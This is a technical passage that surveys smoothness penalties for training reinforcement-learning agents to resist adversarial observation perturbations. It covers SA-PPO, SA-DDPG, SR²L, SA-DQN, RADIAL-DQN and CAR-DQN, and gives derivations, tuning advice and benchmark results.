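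The proof assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. This assumption does not limit the result for the two types of budget in the experiments, because Kumar and colleagues' theorem already covers attackers who act throughout the episode. The bounds rely on sampled episodes and have a stated confidence of 99 per cent.

Li, Panda and Xiang trained agents with different values of β and compared their certified bounds in Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine-maintenance problem. Moderate risk aversion during training generally raised the bounds, even for the ordinary average return. In Lunar Lander, the bounds improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

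The maintenance problem suggests a reason. Doing nothing costs 0, a repair costs 2, and a repair after the machine has worn out costs 5. A good policy repairs the machine once its wear passes a threshold. Risk-averse training lowers this threshold, so a small error in the observed wear of a badly worn machine is less likely to prevent a repair. If the threshold falls too far, the agent wastes money on unnecessary repairs.

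The gains were largest at high attack budgets, where the certificates are least informative. In Lunar Lander, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 and the budgets ran up to 1. The corresponding limit on total variation distance is 0.68 at a budget of 0.1 and 0.99 at 0.25. Beyond that, the method can move almost all the probability to the worst return, so the bound barely depends on how the agent usually performs. Risk-averse training tends to raise the worst returns even without an attack, which could explain much of the improvement.

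## Adding the penalty to PPO and DDPG

The bound on lost return uses total variation distance, which is hard to compute for most policies. Zhang and colleagues replace it with the KL divergence for PPO and the distance between two actions for DDPG, which are both easier to train on. Both algorithms collect all their experience from true observations and use false observations only to calculate the penalty.

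### The PPO penalty

The KL divergence can stand in for total variation distance because it limits how large that distance can be:

total variation distance ≤ √(KL/2)

A PPO policy outputs a Gaussian distribution over actions. Let μ and Σ be its mean and covariance at the true state s, and μ̂ and Σ̂ the same at a false observation ŝ. For a robot with n motors, the KL divergence between the two is

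½ [ log(det Σ̂ / det Σ) + tr(Σ̂⁻¹Σ) + (μ̂ − μ)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (μ̂ − μ) − n ]

PPO learns one covariance for all states, so Σ̂ = Σ. The logarithm is then 0, and the trace is n, which cancels the −n at the end. This leaves

½ (μ̂ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ̂ − μ)

The penalty for a state is the largest value of this expression over B(s). With one motor, the expression is the squared change in the mean action divided by 2σ², where σ is the policy's standard deviation. The table shows the effect of a false observation that shifts the mean by 0.3.

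| σ | KL divergence | Bound on total variation | True total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.87 |

At σ = 0.5 the bound is fairly close to the true total variation distance. At σ = 0.1 it exceeds 1, the largest value that distance can take, so it is useless as a bound, but reducing the penalty still brings the two actions closer together.

The penalty for the same shift in the mean action is 25 times as large at σ = 0.1 as at σ = 0.5. PPO policies usually become less random as they learn, so the penalty can grow during training even if κ and the policy's sensitivity stay the same. A policy could also lower its penalty by becoming more random, without making its mean action any harder to shift. Zhang and colleagues avoid this in their derivation by treating the penalty as a function of only the weights that produce the mean. An implementation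 can do the same by stopping the penalty's gradient from reaching σ.

The bound depends on the worst state, but the penalty is summed over the states in the training data. This makes it easier to optimise, though many smooth states can mask a few very sensitive ones. Squaring the change in action partly makes up for this, because reducing the largest shifts lowers the penalty most. At σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.6 in one state and none in another gives an average penalty of 0.36, whereas a shift of 0.3 in both gives 0.18.

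### The SA-PPO training loop

One iteration of SA-PPO runs as follows:

1. The agent acts on true observations for 2,048 simulator steps.
2. The value network trains on the observed returns, and the algorithm estimates the advantage of each action, as in ordinary PPO.
3. The schedule sets the current budget.
4. For each state, SGLD or convex relaxation estimates the largest possible change in the policy.
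5. The policy trains for ten passes over the data, in batches of 64, to minimise

−(PPO's clipped objective) + κ × (average KL penalty)

The paper's printed algorithm omits the minus sign. The clipped objective should be maximised and the penalty minimised, so they need opposite signs. Following the algorithm as printed would make good actions less likely.

Training took 976 iterations on Hopper and Walker2d and 4,882 on Humanoid. Zhang and colleagues kept the other settings from ordinary PPO and tried penalty weights of 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

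The right weight can differ widely even between similar robots. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library that combines the penalty with ATLA, uses 0.3 on Hopper and Walker2d but 0.03 on HalfCheetah. Part of the difference may come from the policy's standard deviation σ, which starts at 0.5 on HalfCheetah and at 1 on the other two. The same shift in the mean therefore initially produces an unweighted penalty four times as large on HalfCheetah.

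Another option is to increase the weight κ gradually instead of the budget ε. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) applies the PPO penalty to agents that must find routes without colliding, keeping κ at zero at first, then raising it linearly and finally holding it constant. Raising ε gives a gentler start, because PPO's penalty is proportional to κ but grows roughly with the square of ε. A small ε also tightens the relaxation bounds, which a small κ does not do.

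### The DDPG penalty

DDPG's policy is deterministic, so any change in its action gives a total variation distance of 1. This distance can't be used as a training penalty because it is the same for a change of 0.001 in a motor's force as for a full reversal.

Zhang and colleagues solve this by imagining that the agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each motor's action. The outputs at s and ŝ then become two overlapping distributions. If d is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two actions, the total variation distance is

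2Φ(d/2σ) − 1

where Φ is the same normal probability function as in randomised smoothing. For small d this is about 0.4d/σ, so bringing the actions closer together steadily reduces it. A distance of 0.3 with σ = 0.5 gives 0.24, the same as in the PPO example.

The paper gives the small-d formula as √(2/π) × d/σ, or about 0.8d/σ, which is twice the standard value. Its proof adds up the absolute difference between the two distributions but leaves out the factor of one half. This does no harm in training. The penalty is multiplied by κ anyway, so a constant factor only changes which κ gives the same result. The factor 1/σ disappears into κ in the same way, and the penalty in the training algorithm is simply

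max over ŝ in B(s) of ‖μ(s) − μ(ŝ)‖

where μ(s) is now the actor's action.

The guarantee applies only to an agent that adds the noise when it acts, and even then the guarantee is weak. For the Hopper agent whose action can change by at most about 0.05, if rewards lay between 0 and 1, the bound on lost return would be informative only at total variation distances below 0.005. That would require noise with a standard deviation of about 4. Actions range from −1 to 1, so noise that strong would overwhelm them.

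### The SA-DDPG training loop

SA-DDPG repeats these steps:

1. The agent observes the true state, adds exploration noise to its action and stores the experience in the replay buffer.
2. The algorithm draws a random batch from the buffer and updates the critic as in ordinary DDPG.
3. For each state in the batch, SGLD or convex relaxation estimates the largest possible change in action.
4. The actor trains to minimise the average of −Q(s, μ(s)) + κ × (largest change in action).
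5. The older copies of both networks, which supply the critic's targets, move slightly towards the current ones.

The printed algorithm has another sign error here. It adds the gradient of the penalty to the gradient of Q, so a step that raises Q would also raise the penalty.

In SA-PPO the penalty covers only states that the current policy has just visited. An attack can push the robot into states it never reaches otherwise, and there the policy may be as sensitive to small changes in its observations as before. SA-DDPG draws its states from a buffer of up to a million experiences, collected by many earlier policies with exploration noise. Its penalty therefore covers a wider range of states, but no experiment has tested whether this wider coverage helps.

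The weights for DDPG are much larger than those for PPO. Zhang and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3 on InvertedPendulum and Reacher, and 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. The values are large partly because Q is measured in points of return. If every reward were ten times larger, Q would be too, and κ would have to be ten times larger to have the same effect. Most PPO implementations rescale the advantages, which largely removes this problem.

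The paper attributes the smaller weights on InvertedPendulum and Reacher to their low dimensionality, but Reacher has 11 coordinates, as many as Hopper, and its weights are still about 300 times smaller. The scale of the returns explains Reacher's weights better, since a Reacher episode scores about −5 and a Hopper episode about 3,000. It works less well for InvertedPendulum, where Q can reach 100.

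### The original results

The table gives the clean return and the lowest return under five attacks: random noise, the critic attack, MAD, RS, and a combination of RS and MAD. Each figure is an average over 50 episodes.

| Task | No penalty | Penalty with SGLD | Penalty with relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
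| PPO, Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |
| DDPG, Ant | 1,487 / 142 | 2,186 / 2,007 | 2,254 / 1,820 |
| DDPG, Hopper | 3,302 / 606 | 3,068 / 1,609 | 3,128 / 1,202 |
| DDPG, InvertedPendulum | 1,000 / 92 | 1,000 / 423 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| DDPG, Reacher | −4.4 / −27.9 | −5.4 / −12.1 | −5.2 / −12.4 |
| DDPG, Walker2d | 1,870 / 790 | 3,318 / 1,210 | 4,540 / 1,986 |

The penalty raised return under attack in all eight tasks with either solver. Naive adversarial training did much worse. Zhang and colleagues also attacked the PPO agents at several other budgets, and the penalty raised the lowest return at each one.

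The agents are still highly vulnerable to attack. Under the worst attack, the SA-PPO agents lost 60 to 67 per cent of their return on Hopper and about half on Walker2d. These tests predate the stronger SA-RL and PA-AD attacks, under which the agents would probably lose more.

The gain is largest on Humanoid, but the task's scoring makes the result look slightly better than it is. The robot gets 5 points for each step it stays upright, so standing still for all 1,000 steps would score about 5,000. An ordinary PPO agent scores 884 under attack, which means it usually falls within about 180 steps. The SGLD agent scores 6,074, which means it mostly stays up and keeps moving forward. Its return is 92 per cent of normal, but much of that comes from staying upright, so it doesn't show that the agent walks 92 per cent as well.

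The comparison on Humanoid was also fair to ordinary PPO. PPO scored only about 2,000 with its original settings, so Zhang and colleagues searched for better learning rates, which raised its score to about 5,000. SA-PPO scored well with both the original and the new settings.

SGLD gave a higher attacked return than relaxation in six of the eight tasks, probably because relaxation overestimates the possible change in action, so the penalty restricts the policy more than it needs to. The gap was widest on Humanoid, whose 376 coordinates give relaxation the most room for error. However, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) report in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* that the original code implements SGLD incorrectly and that later programs copied the mistake.

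On InvertedPendulum, the two solvers produced very different agents:

| Attack | No penalty | Penalty with SGLD | Penalty with relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Critic | 1,000 | 423 | 1,000 |
| MAD | 1,000 | 733 | 1,000 |
| RS | 92 | 832 | 1,000 |
| RS and MAD combined | 1,000 | 724 | 1,000 |

The SGLD agent is more robust than the ordinary one when judged by the lowest score, but it does worse under three of the five attacks, including MAD, which a smoothness penalty should handle best. The search may have missed harmful observations during training, or the penalty's weight may have been too small to have much effect. The relaxation agent avoided these problems and was the only one to keep a perfect score throughout.

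### How the agents were chosen and how much they varied

For DDPG, Zhang and colleagues trained 11 agents per setting, attacked all of them and reported the one with the median return under its strongest attack. This avoids reporting an attacked return from a lucky agent, but the clean return in the table comes from the same agent and may not be typical of the 11. The rise in clean return on Walker2d from 1,870 to 4,540 could therefore be partly due to which agents had the median attacked return.

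For PPO, the paper plots the spread of returns from at least 15 trained agents per setting. It doesn't give a rule for choosing the agents in its table. The plots are better evidence than the table, and they support the same conclusion. Under the strongest attack, the median and both quartiles were generally higher with the penalty than without it. The DDPG runs showed the same pattern in all five tasks.

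Returns also varied a lot from one episode to the next. The relaxation-trained DDPG agent on Walker2d averaged 1,986 under attack with a standard deviation of 1,993. That average probably mixes episodes in which the robot walked nearly normally with others in which it soon fell. Returns for the SA-PPO agents on Hopper varied much less, with standard deviations of about 50. The 179-point difference between the SGLD and relaxation agents is too large to be chance for these two agents, but it could disappear with two other agents.

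The search over κ gave the penalised methods an extra advantage, because each had four or six weights to choose from while the ordinary agents had no equivalent setting. All the remaining settings were the ones that suited ordinary PPO and DDPG, which favoured those agents. Neither effect could plausibly explain a gain as large as the one on Humanoid, but they make small differences in the table hard to interpret.

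### SR²L, a similar penalty with a different purpose

Shen, Li and colleagues (2020) developed a very similar penalty at about the same time in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*. Their method, SR²L, was meant mainly to help agents learn from less experience, with robustness to false observations as a side benefit. In many physical tasks, similar states require similar actions, so penalising abrupt changes in action steers training away from policies that are unlikely to be good.

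They applied the penalty to DDPG and to trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO that strictly limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies. For TRPO they used Jeffrey's divergence, which averages the KL divergences in both directions. These are equal for Gaussians with the same covariance, so the penalty then differs from SA-PPO's only by a constant factor.

For the DDPG actor they penalised the squared distance between actions, whereas SA-DDPG uses the distance itself. The difference matters when κ is large. Suppose the best action is 2s, the state s has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an action that misses the best one by x loses 50x² points of value. The policy outputs ks, and the attacker can change s by 0.1, so the largest change in action is 0.1k. Minimising the lost value plus the penalty gives these values of k:

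| κ | Plain distance | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.96 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 1.43 |

With the plain distance, a large enough weight κ makes the policy constant. With the squared distance, the penalty almost vanishes for small changes, so the policy keeps reacting at least slightly to its observations. Setting κ too high therefore does less harm with the squared distance, but the penalty is less effective at removing small changes.

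Shen and colleagues also tried smoothing DDPG's critic instead of its actor, by penalising (Q(s, a) − Q(ŝ, a))². This affects the actor only indirectly, and a smooth critic doesn't ensure a smooth policy. For example, if pushing right has value 50 + s and pushing left has value 50 − s, both values change gently with s, but the best action switches from left to right as s rises past zero. The switch does little harm here because the two actions are almost equally good near zero.

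SR²L searches for the worst observation by taking ten gradient steps from a random point near s. The random start avoids the zero gradient at s without adding noise to every step.

Zhang and colleagues set SA-PPO's budget ε to the size of the attack the agent should withstand and searched only over the penalty weight κ. For SR²L, Shen and colleagues searched over both ε, from 0.00001 to 0.1, and the weight, from 0.01 to 100. The best ε for learning quickly may be much smaller than the error an attacker can cause, so an agent tuned this way will not necessarily withstand an attack of a given size.

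Ten agents were trained per task for 500,000 steps. On Swimmer, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, TRPO with the penalty had a higher average clean return than ordinary TRPO and varied less between runs. DDPG improved similarly with either the actor or the critic penalty. As the observation error grew, the penalised agents' returns fell more slowly than those of ordinary agents.

Shen and colleagues' evidence for robustness is weaker than the evidence for SA-PPO and SA-DDPG. They tested disturbances only on Swimmer and HalfCheetah, with ten episodes for each combination of policy and disturbance. Their only deliberate attack was similar to MAD, which is a weak test of an agent trained with a smoothness penalty.

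### Signs of a bad setting

The most obvious failure is a policy that is almost constant. It has a tiny penalty and may lose very little return under attack, but only because it ignores its observations. This is obvious from the score in some tasks, such as balancing a pole, which a constant force can't do. It is easier to miss in Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, which give about 1 point per step for staying upright, so a robot that hardly moves can still score about 1,000. One of the naively trained DDPG agents scored 973 on Hopper in all 50 of its clean episodes, which looks very much like standing still.

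The change in action under attack is easier to interpret when compared with how much the action varies over a normal episode. Suppose an ordinary agent's action has a standard deviation of 0.5 over an episode and an attack can shift it by 0.3. If the figures for a penalised agent are 0.05 and 0.03, the penalty has only scaled both down by a factor of ten, and the attack can still shift the action by 60 per cent of its standard deviation.

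Several other signs are visible during training:

- Clean return drops sharply as the budget rises. This suggests that κ is too high, or that the relaxation bounds have become too loose. In SA-DDPG it is easy to spot because the first million steps have no penalty. Zhang and colleagues note that a larger κ can tighten the certified limits further, but at the cost of performance.
- The penalty is exactly zero after the budget has started to rise. The search is probably stuck at the true state, where the gradient vanishes.
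- PPO's penalty falls while σ rises. The policy may be becoming more random instead of smoother, so it is worth tracking the change in the mean action separately.
- The penalty is low, but a longer search from several random starting points finds much larger changes in action. The training search is too weak, and raising κ won't fix it.
- The relaxation bound is many times larger than any change that a thorough search can find. Most of the penalty is then for changes that may not be possible. A smaller κ or a tighter relaxation may restore some of the lost return.
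- PPO's policy changes too much in a single iteration. Clipping limits only the part of the loss that concerns return, so a heavy penalty can still move the policy a long way over ten passes. The KL divergence between the old and new policies will show this.
- The agent does no better under strong attacks than an ordinary one, and its actions change just as much. If the search is working, κ is probably too low.

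## Adding the penalty to DQN

DQN's penalty measures how close an attack comes to making the agent choose a different action. DDPG's penalty, which measures how far an attack shifts the action, can't be used for Atari games because there is no distance between actions such as "left" and "fire".

### From total variation distance to a hinge loss

DQN takes the action with the highest Q value, so its policy gives that action probability 1 and every other action probability 0. The total variation distance between the action probabilities under the true and false observations is therefore either 0 or 1. It is 0 if the top action stays the same and ½(1 + 1) = 1 if the top action changes.

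As with DDPG, this distance can't serve as a training penalty. It stays at 0 while a false observation shrinks the top action's lead from 0.3 to 0.001, so its gradient is zero even when the action is about to change.

Zhang and colleagues penalise the gap between Q values instead. If a* is the best action at the true observation s, the penalty for that state is

max { max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c }

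where c is a small positive constant. This is a hinge loss, which falls steadily as the gap improves and then goes flat.

For example, with c = 0.2, suppose the chosen action has a Q value of 2.0 and the next-best action has 1.7. The worst false observation lowers the chosen action's value to 1.8 and raises the other's to 1.9. The agent then picks the wrong action, and the loss is the difference, 0.1. Training keeps lowering the loss until the chosen action leads by 0.2 even at the worst observation. If it already leads by 0.5 there, the loss stays at its minimum of −0.2 and gives no gradient, so only the ordinary temporal-difference loss still affects that state.

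Both Q values in the gap come from the same false observation. An attack that lowered every Q value by 10 would add nothing to the penalty, because the agent would still choose the same action.

As with PPO and DDPG, the agent collects all its experience from true observations. Zhang and colleagues tried penalty weights κ of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. They could use the same three values for all four games partly because training clips every reward to between −1 and 1, which keeps Q on a similar scale.

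### How the problem differs from classification

Keeping the top action unchanged is much like keeping an image classifier's label unchanged, with a* as the correct label. Attacks and bounds designed for classifiers therefore work here with little modification, and Zhang and colleagues note that a standard classification loss could replace the hinge.

This label, however, comes from the Q network that the penalty is training. If the network is wrong about the best action, the penalty still trains it to keep choosing that action when the observation is perturbed.

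Suppose the network correctly values "left" at 1.9 but values "right" at 1.8 when its true value is 2.0. The agent tries "right" on only 2 per cent of its visits to this state. On average, the temporal-difference loss pulls the estimate for "right" upwards with a strength of 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004. The penalty pushes it down with a strength of κ, say 0.01, because "left" leads by less than 0.2. The estimate for "right" falls to about 1.7 and stays there, so the agent never learns that "right" is better. The effect may be weaker in practice, because states share network weights and SA-DQN replays experiences with large errors more often.

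This example didn't need an attack. PPO's and DDPG's penalties vanish when the budget is zero, but DQN's doesn't if two actions have similar values. It is therefore important that SA-DQN trains without a penalty for the first 1.5 million steps, which gives the network time to find good actions.

Using a separate network for acting avoids the problem. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the imitation method of Fischer and colleagues can constrain the acting network without much effect on the Q function. But the agent's performance is then limited by how well the acting network imitates. In RoadRunner, Fischer and colleagues' agent scored 12,107 with no attack, far below the 44,638 of the better SA-DQN agent.

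### Results on four Atari games

The table gives clean return and return under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 1/255. The last column is the share of actions that the bounds prove no attack can change. The figures come from Zhang and colleagues, except the RoadRunner scores for ordinary DQN, which come from a re-run by Oikarinen and colleagues.

| Game | Ordinary DQN | SA-DQN, gradient search | SA-DQN, relaxation | Certified, relaxation |
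|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / −21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 34.0 / 0 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,308 / 56 | 1,245 / 1,006 | 1,235 / 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 43,390 / 0 | 34,032 / 20,402 | 44,638 / 44,732 | 47.5% |

With relaxation, the attack made almost no difference in any game. By comparison, an agent given naive adversarial training scored 14 points under attack in RoadRunner.

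This protection can lower scores when there is no attack. In Freeway, the relaxation agent scored 30 in every episode, with or without the attack, whereas ordinary DQN scored 34 when not attacked. Judged by average return alone, ordinary DQN is the better choice if fewer than about 12 per cent of episodes are attacked.

In RoadRunner the attack did no measurable harm, yet the bounds certified fewer than half of the actions. Oikarinen and colleagues certified 60.2 per cent of actions when they tested SA-DQN in the same game, and Li and colleagues certified 81.9 per cent. The certified share depends on the agent and on how tight the bounds are, so it is a poor way to compare results from different papers.

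Under attack, relaxation did better than the gradient search in three games and equally well in Pong. For PPO and DDPG, the search did better in six of eight tasks. This is probably because failing to find the worst observation matters more for DQN. A robot's actions change continuously, so when the search misses the worst observation, the penalty only slightly underestimates the change in action. With DQN, the missed observation can switch the action completely, and a short search over 7,056 pixels can easily miss one that does.

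Zhang and colleagues trained for only 6 million frames, whereas most DQN papers use 20 million, so the clean returns may be lower than those reported elsewhere. In RoadRunner, they updated the older copy of the network every 32,000 steps for SA-DQN but every 2,000 for ordinary DQN, so the comparison in that game doesn't test the penalty alone.

PGD isn't always the most harmful attack. Sun and colleagues later attacked SA-DQN agents in RoadRunner and BankHeist with several methods, including PA-AD, and found these agents much harder to attack than ordinary ones. They also note that the SA-DQN agents play in a simpler Atari set-up than usual.

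### RADIAL-DQN at larger budgets

Oikarinen and colleagues' own defence, RADIAL-DQN, penalises overlap between the ranges of Q values that different actions could have under attack, and gives more weight to overlaps that could lead to a much worse action. They trained it at a budget of 1/255 and tested it at budgets up to 5/255. The SA-DQN agents in their comparison used relaxation and the same training budget.

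| Game and agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −19.8 |
| Pong, RADIAL-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway, SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| Freeway, RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| BankHeist, SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
| BankHeist, RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
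| RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

RADIAL-DQN and SA-DQN perform almost equally in RoadRunner at 1/255, but at 5/255 RADIAL-DQN keeps about half of its return while SA-DQN loses nearly all of its own. In Pong, SA-DQN falls from a perfect score at 3/255 to almost the worst possible score at 5/255. A good result at the training budget is therefore weak evidence of robustness to larger attacks. SA-DQN's hinge may contribute to these drops, since widening an action's lead beyond c doesn't reduce the penalty further.

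RADIAL-DQN uses interval bounds alone, which Zhang and colleagues avoided because such loose bounds can make training unstable. The bounds worked well in RADIAL-DQN and made training faster. Including the initial ordinary training, RADIAL-DQN took 17 hours and SA-DQN took 35 hours on the same hardware.

Freeway returns rose slightly under some attacks. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that PGD only makes the agent act differently, and a different action is sometimes better. They take this as a sign that the attack is weak, and propose a further test called greedy worst-case reward (GWC). At each step, GWC finds every action that the bounds can't rule out and takes the one with the lowest Q value. If the bounds are 1.5 to 1.9 for "left", 1.7 to 2.1 for "right" and 0.9 to 1.2 for "fire", an attack might make the agent choose "left" or "right", but never "fire". GWC then takes whichever of the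 two has the lower Q value at the true observation.

In RoadRunner, SA-DQN scored 0 on this test and RADIAL-DQN scored 45,770. SA-DQN's score doesn't prove that an attack this harmful exists, because the bounds may be loose. GWC isn't a guaranteed minimum either, because the action with the lowest Q value now may not lead to the worst episode. But in a short Freeway test, GWC matched an exhaustive search in every episode at three of five budgets, and in 37 of 40 episodes at the other two.

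Some of DQN's fragility may come from the network or the algorithm instead of the games. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested A3C, which learns a policy and a value function as PPO does. With no defence, their A3C agent scored 34,420 in RoadRunner without an attack, 31,040 at 1/255 and 3,025 at 3/255. Ordinary DQN scored 0 at 1/255. They suggest that A3C was more robust because its network used max-pooling, which dampens small changes in pixels, and because its more random training may have taught it to recover from occasional odd actions.

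Regularisation that succeeds in these games can fail elsewhere. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) tested RADIAL-DQN in a gridworld with continuous positions, where it averaged −100 even with no attack. The paper's own method, which uses beliefs about the true state, averaged 163 with no attack and between 114 and 177 under attack. The paper reports that other defences based on regularisation also failed there, probably because nearby positions in the gridworld need different actions, as in the three-state example.

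### CAR-DQN and the largest error in Q

SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN add a penalty to the ordinary loss. CAR-DQN, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the loss itself. As they argued, a network's Q values can be accurate on average even if every state has a nearby observation that leads to a bad action, so robustness requires the largest error to be small.

Training can't measure this error because nobody knows the true values, Q*. It can measure the Bellman error, which is the difference between Q(s, a) and the expected value of r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Let δ be the largest Bellman error and e the largest error in Q. Errors in the next state's values change the target by at most γe, so

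e ≤ δ + γe, which gives e ≤ δ/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, if the largest Bellman error is 0.01, no Q value is wrong by more than 1. Li and colleagues prove that in some problems a small average Bellman error gives no such guarantee. Even when no Q value is wrong by more than 1, the network could still rank two actions wrongly when their true values differ by almost 2.

For each stored experience (s, a, r, s′), CAR-DQN computes the error

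max over ŝ in B(s) of | r + γ max Q′(s′, a′) − Q(ŝ, a) |

The loss compares a target based on what happened at the true state with the network's prediction at the worst false observation. Training therefore pushes the network to give action a the same, correct value throughout B(s). The loss doesn't depend on which action the network currently prefers, so it wouldn't preserve the mistake in the left-and-right example. It also needs no penalty weight κ.

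CAR-DQN weights each error x in a batch in proportion to exp(x/λ), because using only the largest error would waste most of the data. For errors of 1 and 3, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88 when λ = 1, and 0.45 and 0.55 when λ = 10. A very small λ leaves only the largest error, and a very large one gives a plain average.

The target used for ŝ is an approximation because it describes what happened when the simulator was at s, while the correct target would describe what happens when the agent is really at ŝ. The difference is small if rewards and transitions change little within B(s). If they change sharply, reducing the training loss too far may increase the real error. Li and colleagues identify this as a possible cause of instability.

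CAR-DQN was tested with perturbations of up to 1/255. The table gives each agent's clean return and the lower of its returns under two attacks on the best action. All the agents also scored a perfect 21 in Pong.

| Game | SA-DQN, search | CAR-DQN, search | SA-DQN, relaxation | CAR-DQN, interval bounds (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.6 / 21.1 | 34.0 / 33.7 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 33.3 / 33.2 |
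| BankHeist | 1,249 / 966 | 1,307 / 1,243 | 1,236 / 1,232 | 1,356 / 1,357 |
| RoadRunner | 33,380 / 20,482 | 49,700 / 43,286 | 46,372 / 44,960 | 49,500 / 48,050 |

CAR-DQN gains the most with the gradient search, more than doubling SA-DQN's return under attack in RoadRunner. It also avoids most of the loss of clean return in Freeway. Training took about 14 hours, compared with 27 for SA-DQN and 12 for RADIAL-DQN. All these agents started from an ordinary DQN and trained for another 4.5 million steps, so any improvement in clean return over that DQN could be partly due to the extra training.

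Li and colleagues also varied the loss to test their argument. The results for RoadRunner show which part matters most:

| Error that training reduces | Clean return | Attacked return |
|---|---|---|
| Average error at true observations | 43,795 | 0 |
| Average of the worst errors in each B(s) | 40,890 | 36,740 |
| Weighted towards larger errors (λ = 1) | 49,500 | 48,050 |
| Only the largest error in the batch | 25,160 | 24,540 |

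Most of the robustness comes from searching for the worst error around each state, even when training then averages these errors over the batch. Giving the worst states extra weight helps further, but training on only the single worst state does badly. The experiment therefore supports the claim that errors close to each state must be small, but gives weaker support for concentrating on the largest error over all states.

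### Evidence that robust training distorts Q values

In the left-and-right example, the penalty pushed down the value of an action that the agent seldom tried. As long as the hinge is active and the error is below 1, the value of an action that the agent takes on a fraction p of its visits ends up about κ/p too low. With κ = 0.01 and p = 0.02, the error is 0.5, while the value of the usual action rises by only about 0.01. The distortion should therefore fall mainly on actions that the agent doesn't choose.

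There is some evidence of such errors. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) cites a paper by Ezgi Korkmaz on inaccurate Q values for non-optimal actions in adversarially trained agents. The evidence from Li and colleagues is less direct. They found that clean return tended to fall during robust training for SA-DQN in BankHeist and for RADIAL-DQN in RoadRunner. They attribute this to robustness objectives that conflict with the ordinary loss and lead the agent to learn worse actions. The falling returns are consistent with distorted Q values but could have other causes. A more direct test would force the agent to take each action in turn and compare the resulting return with the network's prediction.

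Wrong Q values for unchosen actions do no immediate harm if the top action is still correct, but they make some robustness tests less reliable. An attack that targets the action with the lowest Q value may pick a fairly harmless one, and so may the GWC test. An attacker can avoid this by training a separate Q network on the finished agent's behaviour, as RS does for robots.

Korkmaz also argues that robust training can make agents more fragile in other ways. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* reports that ordinary training produced more robust policies than the leading adversarial methods when the changes to observations were more natural. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Is Neither Robust nor Safe* adds that robustly trained agents generalise less well. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches a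 similar conclusion about certified adversarial training, which it says includes SA-DQN.

These findings are consistent with the Atari results, because the penalty covers only changes of up to ε per pixel. Changing the brightness or contrast can alter pixels by far more, and Oikarinen and colleagues leave such changes to future work. Their own tests of generalisation are more encouraging, though they used PPO instead of DQN. On unseen game levels with no attack, PPO with the RADIAL loss scored about the same as ordinary PPO in FruitBot (both 26.1) and CoinRun (both 6.7), and slightly lower in Jumper (3.9 against 4.2).

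## Penalties that count harm, and setting their weight

The smoothness penalty measures how far a false observation can shift an agent's action, but not how much harm the shift does. For example, it penalises a change in steering equally whether the car is on an open road, where drifting between two lanes does almost no harm, or beside a wall, where the same change causes a crash.

Suppose that in each place the agent picks the better of two actions with probability 0.9, and that the worst false observation lowers this to 0.7. With invented action values, the two cases compare as follows:

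| | Open road | Beside the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Q of the better action | 80 | 80 |
| Q of the worse action | 79 | 20 |
| Advantages of the two actions | +0.1 and −0.9 | +6 and −54 |
| Total variation distance | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expected loss from the attack | 0.2 | 12 |

The attack does 60 times as much harm beside the wall, but a penalty based on total variation distance or KL divergence is the same in both columns. The training methods RADIAL and WocaR-RL take this harm into account.

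### RADIAL: the worst loss within the output bounds

RADIAL, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, computes PPO's own loss at the worst action probabilities that an attack could cause:

1. Interval bounds give the range of the policy's outputs over B(s).
2. If an action in the training data has a positive advantage, the loss uses the lowest probability in that range. If the advantage is negative, it uses the highest.
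3. These probabilities replace the real ones in PPO's clipped objective.

Beside the wall, the good action gets a probability of 0.7 and the bad one 0.3. The average advantage is 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 54 = −12, so the loss is 12. On the open road, the loss is 0.2. Clipping doesn't reduce either loss, because it only limits improvements.

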